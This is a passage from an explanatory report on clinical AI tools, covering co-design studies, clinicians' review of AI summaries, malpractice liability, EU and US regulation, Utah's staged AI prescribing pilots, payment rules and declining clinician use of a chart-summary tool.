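The retrained version failed to give a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases and to suggest needed tests in 39%. It had also learned the doctors' unfriendly tone and their habit of skipping recommended questions.

This is weaker evidence than the randomised trial because no real patient answered the questions and no specialist used the reports. The experts had also helped refine PreA, and they scored both versions on scales from the co-design process. They may therefore have favoured the qualities they had asked for.

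The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of co-design either, because both versions were co-designed. When the co-designed instructions conflicted with patterns learned from the recordings, the model tended to follow the recordings, so the experiment mainly shows that a chatbot trained on hurried consultations will imitate them. The trial did not include a version of PreA that engineers had designed alone, which the researchers would have needed to measure what the participants contributed. It can therefore show that PreA shortens consultations, but not that co-design is the reason.

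Several of the same researchers also developed a chatbot for people to consult in their communities. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had participants and researchers swap roles. Patients and health workers decided what would count as success, while researchers acted as users and recorded where they got stuck. The first phase involved 20 patients and carers and 16 community health workers, who found it difficult to start a conversation with a chatbot, correct its mistakes and control the length of the conversation.

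Field tests revealed problems that the workshops in Beijing had not solved. In one pilot, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking to typing. In another, only 4 of 10 people in mountainous areas could finish a consultation, because of poor network connections. The researchers added speech recognition and offline functions.

All 2,113 people in a later trial used the co-designed chatbot, so the trial tested short lessons on talking to it rather than the chatbot itself. The lessons raised the average score for awareness of one's health needs from 2.34 to 2.95 out of 5. They also made conversations 22% longer (1,496 words against 1,222), which may produce better histories but gives anyone who checks the transcripts more to read.

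### What specialists would hand over

In three studies, researchers asked clinicians in other fields about AI that collects or summarises patients' data. After their design sessions, Yang and colleagues had four people who work in cancer care test the prototype. Dangol and colleagues interviewed 20 parents of children in speech therapy, turned their ideas into six illustrated concepts, and surveyed 20 speech-language pathologists about the concepts. In *MIND* (2026), 16 mental health clinicians tried a dashboard that summarises several kinds of patient data, including transcripts of therapy sessions.

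| Study | Work the AI could take over | What professionals would keep checking | Extra work they feared or noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Daily symptom questions; sorting patients by urgency | The patient's condition and any medical advice | Check-ins that are too long for patients |
| Dangol and colleagues | Planning exercises; correcting pronunciation | Whether the practice suits the child | Progress notes and device upkeep for parents |
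| *MIND* | Summarising recent data before a session | The raw data behind the summary | Too much clicking |

In two of the three studies, the professionals worried about extra work for patients or families. Some speech therapists thought AI would save time by preparing exercises, and one expected families to practise much more often as a result. Others feared that parents would have to upload reports, maintain a device and fit more sessions into their week. One also pointed out that parents' progress notes may not record how much prompting a child needed, which a therapist must know to judge a correct answer.

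The therapists wanted a professional to oversee the practice, but the study did not estimate how long that would take. Therapists typically recommend five to seven practice sessions a week of 5 to 15 minutes each, which adds up to at least 25 minutes a week per child. Even at that minimum, a therapist with 40 children would need almost 17 hours a week to listen to every recording. They would have to rely on the AI's summaries, check a sample or review only the children who seem to be struggling.

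The therapists judged storyboards, not a working tool, and they might discover different problems once families started using one. A quarter of them were already concerned about AI's impact on their profession and another quarter were unsure about its role, so some of their objections may have been to AI in general.

### What the AI may tell patients

Clinicians were much more comfortable with an AI that reports to them than with one that advises patients. Many of PreA's specialists welcomed its suggested diagnoses, but the cancer staff objected when a test version of their chatbot told a patient, "That's great! You are maintaining well." One coordinator pointed out that this was a medical assessment, and that a good appetite doesn't show that a patient is recovering well.

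Yang and colleagues therefore told the chatbot not to assess patients' health or give them instructions. It may explain terms such as "constipation", and it must make clear that it can't respond to emergencies. Two annotators later checked 200 turns from real patients' conversations and found no assessments, misunderstandings or made-up information. The true error rate could still be about 1.5% per turn, in which case nearly one in five 13-turn conversations would contain an error.

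Three of the five patients, by contrast, hoped for a chatbot that would answer their questions and suggest what to do about their symptoms. Several had found it hard to reach their doctors after surgery. A chatbot that only collects information is safer, but these patients would still be waiting for the same busy staff, so it helps them only if someone reads their answers promptly.

Parents may also need a different version of the results from the one clinicians see. In *More Than 1v1* (2026), speech-language pathologists reviewed and corrected AI analyses of videos of parents playing and talking with their children. The pathologists also set limits on how the tool should translate its clinical findings for parents. The specialist therefore has to check both whether the analysis is right and whether the parent will understand it correctly.

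### Alarms and reassuring answers

The researchers had used red, yellow and green to show how severe a patient's symptom was, but the cancer staff wanted colours to show how important each type of symptom was, and numbers to show its severity. Under their scheme, any report of breathlessness appears in red, even if the patient rates it 1 out of 10. The staff explained that stoic patients often call a serious symptom manageable.

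This rule should reduce the number of dangerous symptoms that staff overlook, but it will increase false alarms. Six of the 13 questions can produce a red warning. If a clinic follows 50 patients and one in ten is slightly breathless on a given day, the breathlessness question alone would produce five red warnings that day. The staff who tested the prototype gave it an excellent usability score (93.75 out of 100), but they reviewed a report on only one invented patient. Their score doesn't show how the colours would work with dozens of patients and frequent warnings.

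A report of no problems also needs checking, because the chatbot may not have asked about every topic. When patients in a test reported no notable problems, a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, covered only 56% of the 13 topics on average. Yang and colleagues then instructed it to list the status of every question before choosing the next one. This raised coverage to 94%, but the chatbot still missed an average of 0.8 topics per conversation. A review screen should therefore show clearly whether a patient said no or was never asked.

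*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) describes a chatbot that interviews patients and people who know them well about symptoms of dementia. Its developers hope that clinicians can trust it when it marks symptoms as absent and concentrate on the rest. This would require very high sensitivity. If a patient has ten symptoms and the chatbot detects each with 95% probability, there is a 40% chance that it will wrongly mark at least one as absent.

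A patient and a relative may also give conflicting accounts, and the developers want to present both without favouring either. Combining them into one history would make the summary quicker to read, but it would hide a disagreement the neurologist needs to know about.

The chatbot recorded some symptoms that the clinicians had not. Its developers acknowledge that this may not be an advantage, because the clinicians may have been right to ask only the questions they needed.

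### Transcripts, summaries and privacy

Clinicians in most of these studies wanted both a summary and the original data. But a 1,200-word transcript takes about five minutes to read at an ordinary speed, which is longer than PreA's specialists spent with each patient.

As a compromise, the cancer staff suggested linking each coloured dot on their screen to the relevant part of the conversation, so that they could check a worrying answer without reading the rest. Like the source links in MedAgentBrief's drafts, these links wouldn't reveal omissions. One tester also wanted the screen to say "patient reported" instead of "discussion", so that colleagues could tell whether a person or the chatbot had spoken to the patient.

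One mental health clinician in *MIND* said they would generally trust the AI "as long as I can check the raw data myself". The condition is reasonable, but the option to check can make clinicians trust a summary more even if they never check the data.

Several clinicians in the same study doubted whether word-for-word transcripts of therapy sessions should be used at all, because they worried about confidentiality and patients' discomfort. A cancer patient who answers a chatbot's questions about pain expects the clinic to read the answers, but a therapy patient may have intended a remark only for the therapist. A full transcript could therefore be a useful safeguard in cancer care but discourage patients from speaking honestly in mental health care.

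Privacy can also conflict with usefulness, because an AI usually needs more personal information to tailor a summary to a patient. The heart rehabilitation and exercise professionals in the study by Pakianathan and colleagues wanted better-tailored AI summaries but also had concerns about privacy.

### How acceptance depends on the task

In mental health care, clinicians' willingness to use AI depends on the task, how much control they keep and how much harm a mistake could do. *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) draws this conclusion from 35 studies published since 2020. Clinicians were most willing to use AI for notes, reports and session summaries. They saw promise in tools that screen or monitor patients and report to a clinician, but were more cautious about AI that makes diagnostic or treatment decisions, responds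 to a crisis or provides therapy.

This ranking reflects the risks clinicians perceive, which may differ from the real ones. They considered documentation relatively low risk, but some of the AI-drafted notes at Davis contained potentially serious errors. A session summary that leaves out a patient's suicidal thoughts could be as dangerous as bad advice from a chatbot. Clinics should therefore use each tool's measured errors to decide how carefully to check it, even when their staff are comfortable with it.

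There is also little evidence on specific tools. Of the 35 studies, 14 were about AI in general, while only four covered documentation tools and three covered symptom monitoring or prediction. Most participants described their attitudes in surveys or interviews, and many had little experience with AI in their clinical work. Their views could become more or less favourable after using a particular tool for several months.

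Hudson and colleagues found that some clinicians were reluctant because they felt unprepared to use or evaluate AI, not because they rejected it. Better screens would not solve this, so the reviewers recommend training as well as co-design. Training may make clinicians more willing to use a tool, but the Pakistani trial suggests it won't be enough to protect them from the tool's errors.

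## Responsibility, payment and continued use in clinics

A clinician who signs an AI-written report is responsible for everything in it, including parts they did not read. Laws in Europe and the United States require or reward human review, but they don't specify how many errors reviewers must catch. Payment for this review is inconsistent. In a 2026 trial at UCLA, clinicians used an AI tool less each month, even though it made their work feel easier.

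### What a signature commits the clinician to

A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States generally has to show that the clinician was less careful than a reasonable clinician in the same field, and that this caused an injury. It makes little difference whether the mistake began with the doctor, a junior colleague or a program. Suppose Ruth tells the chatbot that she once had a bleeding ulcer, but its summary omits this. Her cardiologist signs the summary and prescribes a blood thinner, and she bleeds. A careful cardiologist would have asked about past bleeding anyway, so the chatbot's omission is a poor defence.

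The transcript could weaken the defence further, because it proves that the clinic had the information. Doctors in design workshops wanted transcripts as a safeguard, but a transcript that nobody reads may be more useful in Ruth's legal case than in her care.

The law expects reasonable care, so a court could accept that a doctor verified the drugs and diagnoses in a report but not the patient's occupation, especially if a professional body had recommended doing so. Without such a recommendation, a doctor who leaves anything unchecked takes a personal risk, which helps explain why accurate drafts may save so little time.

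Ignoring the AI carries a risk too. If the software labels part of Ruth's recording as a dangerous rhythm and the cardiologist dismisses it as noise, the label may stay in the record, where a court could see it. A doctor who worries about both risks may order another test whether or not Ruth needs one.

Malpractice insurance may not cover errors involving AI. Zhang and colleagues cite articles from 2024 reporting that policies often cover human errors but exclude AI-related incidents, and that physicians keep full liability when they use AI. Insurers may have changed their policies since then. The distinction is also hard to apply, because when a doctor signs an AI-written draft that contains a wrong dose, the error is both the AI's and the doctor's. A clinic would be wise to get its insurer's position in writing before introducing a tool.

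The patient may also have a claim against the hospital, for its employees' negligence or for choosing a poor tool. Claims against developers are about to become easier in the European Union, whose revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must therefore prove that the software was defective, but not that the developer was negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

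According to the National Law Review, healthcare providers in Utah cannot defend a violation of the state's 2024 AI law by blaming the AI or its manufacturer. This rule covers only violations of that law, not malpractice in general.

There is little evidence on what happens to patients after an AI error. El Arab and colleagues searched for studies of AI in nursing and related work up to September 2026. None of the 28 included reports evaluated who was held responsible for such an error or how the patient could obtain redress.

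### Laws that require or reward review

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Developers must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Hospitals must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

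Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. A scribe that only drafts notes may not count as a medical device, and if it doesn't, this oversight duty would probably not cover it.

A hospital could satisfy these requirements and still have reviewers who miss serious errors. The doctors who oversaw g-AMIE had this kind of control and let serious problems through. To address this, regulators would have to ask for evidence that the screen lets reviewers catch errors and evidence of how often they do.

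California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to disclose this and explain how to reach a human. The law does not require clinicians to review these messages, but a clinic can omit the notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

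This exemption makes sense if the reviewer corrects the message, but most of the primary care doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation did not adequately correct the errors in AI-drafted replies. A real patient would have received those errors with no notice that AI had written the reply.

In the US, whether software is regulated as a medical device also depends partly on whether clinicians can review its reasoning. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software that advises health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as an ECG, so DeepRhythmAI could not qualify. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses directly to patients could not qualify either, because the software must advise health professionals. A tool that summarises a patient's history and suggests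 diagnoses to a doctor might qualify.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026 and now intends not to enforce device requirements for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. This spares doctors a list of poor alternatives but gives them less to compare. The exemption requires that doctors be able to review the software's reasoning, but it doesn't require them to do so. A specialist who reads for 15 seconds, as in the PreA trial, would have little time to review it.

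### Utah's experiment with reducing review

Utah allows some companies to reduce physician review in stages. Under a pilot announced in October 2026, an app from Nolla Health can prescribe acne creams to adults without an office visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral medicines.

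Published accounts of the review rules differ. The table compares the rules in *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) with those in a company post reported in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026).

| Stage | Rules according to ASCO AI in Oncology | Rules according to Lund |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it | Two physicians independently approve each prescription |
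| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case at least weekly |
| Later patients | A physician checks a sample each week | A physician checks 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

The differences in review timing affect how long a mistake can last. A patient might use an unsuitable cream for about a day if review is daily, or for a week if it is weekly. The binding rules are in the safety protocol Nolla submitted, which the state incorporated into its contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

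According to Lund, the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The 95% target is not very demanding, since Nolla reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. With only 100 patients, the AI could also reach the target by luck. If physicians agreed with it 93% of the time in the long run, it would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95 agreements in the first 100 cases.

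Agreement is also weak evidence if the physicians see the AI's choice before making their own, because clinicians in experiments accepted many wrong recommendations. Agreement would be more convincing if each physician chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, at least during the first stage. The state would then also learn how often two physicians agree. If they agreed in only 90% of cases when choosing independently, 95% agreement with an AI whose answer they had already seen would suggest that the AI had influenced them.

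The target of no serious adverse events is a weak test of safety at this stage. If none occur among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Serious reactions to acne creams are probably much rarer than that, so even a poor tool would probably meet the target.

Before letting the AI prescribe without prior approval, the state should know how reliably the AI turns away people it should not treat, such as someone whose rash is not acne or someone who is pregnant and should avoid certain creams. Nolla could test this with invented patients.

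Moving from checking every case to checking a sample requires evidence about patients' health. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so if the second stage ends after its minimum of eight weeks, some patients may not yet know whether theirs has worked. Nolla would have to contact them later, including those who have stopped using the app, because they may have left when their treatment failed.

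A 10% sample will miss most rare mistakes. If five of 1,000 monthly prescriptions were seriously wrong, the sample would include none of them in about 59% of months. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch some of the mistakes the sample misses, but only if the patient notices the problem and reports it.

These three stages may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes would do limited harm. They would be reckless for Ruth's blood thinner, because a wrong prescription could cause a fatal bleed before anyone reviewed it.

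Utah's medical licensing board had already objected to an earlier pilot with higher stakes, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The second rule would be much safer, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would provide hardly any evidence about most of the drugs.

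In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, arguing that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This is a reasonable defence of the first phase if the physicians' review works. But the board was worried about renewals without enough clinical oversight, and that risk grows in the later phases.

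The state's reply requires "consistent safety" before the next phase but gives no figure for it. It does say that reviewers assess how risky each disagreement between the AI and the physician is, which is useful because a percentage of agreement would count a missed drug interaction the same as a trivial difference of opinion.

Utah places more responsibility on the company as the physician's role shrinks. Under its agreement, Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring its service and cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The state also says that it does not endorse the technology.

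However, Utah cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology's report whether Nolla's app is a medical device and whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot began. The exemption for decision support does not seem to apply, because the app analyses images of patients' faces and, from the second stage, prescribes before any professional has reviewed the case.

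### Who pays for the reviewer's time

Nolla charges patients from $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, that fee pays for about two minutes of review, or one minute for each of the two physicians in the first stage. Checking only 10% of prescriptions would cut the cost of routine review by about 90%. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to reach the third stage, which is a good argument for having the state decide when it can move to that stage.

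Where patients don't pay directly, the clinic depends on what insurers will cover. Medicare, the US government's insurance mainly for people over 65, pays for remote monitoring by the month. Until the end of 2025, a clinic could bill for supplying a device only if it recorded data on at least 16 days out of 30. The clinic could bill for managing the patient's care only if its staff spent at least 20 minutes on it that month, including at least one live conversation with the patient or a carer.

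New billing codes that took effect in January 2026 cover 2 to 15 days of data and 10 to 19 minutes of work. The shorter time block pays about half as much as the 20-minute one and also requires a live conversation. The change helps clinics whose patients need only brief attention, but it still doesn't pay for the five minutes a nurse spends looking through normal readings.

Paying by the minute also weakens the financial case for AI. If a clinic spends 20 minutes a month on each of 100 patients and a summarising tool halves this, the clinic saves almost 17 hours of staff time a month but loses about half of its payment for the work. If the tool reduced the work to nine minutes per patient, the clinic would lose the whole payment. It could still gain financially by monitoring more patients, if enough of them needed it.

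Medicare pays clinics for each monitoring period of up to 30 days for an implanted loop recorder, however many alerts arrive. A filter that hides false alarms therefore saves staff time without reducing the clinic's income. This gives clinics a reason to buy filters, but little financial reason to check what the filters hide.

For an ordinary visit, American doctors can set their fee by the complexity of the problem or by the total time they spend on the patient that day. Reading an AI-taken history counts towards that time only if the doctor does it on the day of the visit. A doctor who bills by complexity earns nothing extra for reading it. Oversight like that in the g-AMIE trial fits this scheme poorly, because the doctor may spend several minutes approving a case without seeing the patient.

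### What clinicians do after the first month

The clearest recent evidence on continued use comes from a randomised trial at UCLA by Chin, Zhu and colleagues. They tested a tool that summarises patients' charts and is built into Epic, a widely used electronic health record. The trial's registration, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes a plan to give the tool to half of 284 outpatient physicians for 90 days while the others worked as usual. The results below come from Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), a summary of the researchers' August 2026 preprint.

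The trial took place in early 2026 and covered 42 specialties. The tool automatically generated 74,474 summaries, and clinicians interacted with 14.2% of them. That works out at roughly 520 summaries per clinician, of which each used about 75. Use also fell over time:

| | First month | Third month |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who used the tool that month | 88.7% | 66.2% |
| Summaries that clinicians interacted with | 21.5% | 10.5% |

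Two thirds of the clinicians were still using the tool in the third month, but for about half as many of the summaries as at the start. Some may have learned which patients it helped with, such as new patients with long histories, and sensibly ignored it for the rest. Others may have given up on it. The totals do not distinguish between these groups, and 90 days is too short to show whether use levelled off or kept falling.

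The tool saved only 1.2 seconds per charting encounter, and 57.1% of users raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations. Yesil Science concludes that clinicians stopped using the tool because they did not trust the summaries and had to double-check them. That is plausible, but users who raised concerns in a survey did not necessarily stop because of them. The small time saving could explain the decline just as well.

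Despite all this, the clinicians' task load was 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale, and their burnout score was 0.20 points lower on a 4-point scale. It is a little surprising that a tool they mostly ignored reduced task load nearly as much as the scribes in UCLA's earlier trial did. They may have used it for their most tiring charts, or, as with the scribes, part of the relief may come from simply having an AI tool.

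Other tools have higher measured use, though researchers count it in different ways:

| Tool | What counted as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chart summaries at UCLA | The clinician interacted with the summary | 14.2% of summaries |
| Draft replies at New York University | The clinician started from the draft | 19.4% of drafts shown |
| Nabla scribe at UCLA | The doctor used it in the visit | 29.5% of visits |
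| MedAgentBrief discharge summaries | The doctor used AI text in the final note | 57% of discharges |

The first two tools produced text whether or not the clinician wanted it, which partly explains their low rates. Doctors choose whether to use a scribe for each visit, so 29.5% is a better measure of demand. Discharge summaries are long and doctors have to produce them anyway, which may be why their rate is highest.

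Averages can also hide large differences between clinicians. UCSF DoC-IT's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* describes a study of more than 1,400 clinicians at Mass General Brigham and Emory Healthcare, nearly half of whom used a scribe for most of their visits. The share of participating physicians with burnout fell from 51% to 29%, though the drop may partly reflect which physicians stayed in the study and answered the later survey. In the much smaller MedAgentBrief pilot, burnout fell on average but rose for two of the ten doctors who answered, according to TechTarget.

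Surveys of clinicians' willingness to use AI are a poor substitute for these measurements. Many of the mental health clinicians in the studies that Hudson and colleagues reviewed had little experience with AI at work, so their answers were largely predictions. Even clinicians who have used a tool may report that it helps and then open it less often, as the UCLA trial shows. A hospital that surveyed its staff after three months would have seen lower burnout and might have renewed the contract without noticing that nearly nine in ten summaries went unused.

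Usage logs show whether a clinician opened a report, but not whether they checked it. Frequent use of heart monitor software may not indicate trust either, because someone at the clinic has to deal with the alerts whether or not they trust the software. A hospital would learn more by also testing whether clinicians catch planted errors, and by asking those who stopped using a tool why they stopped.
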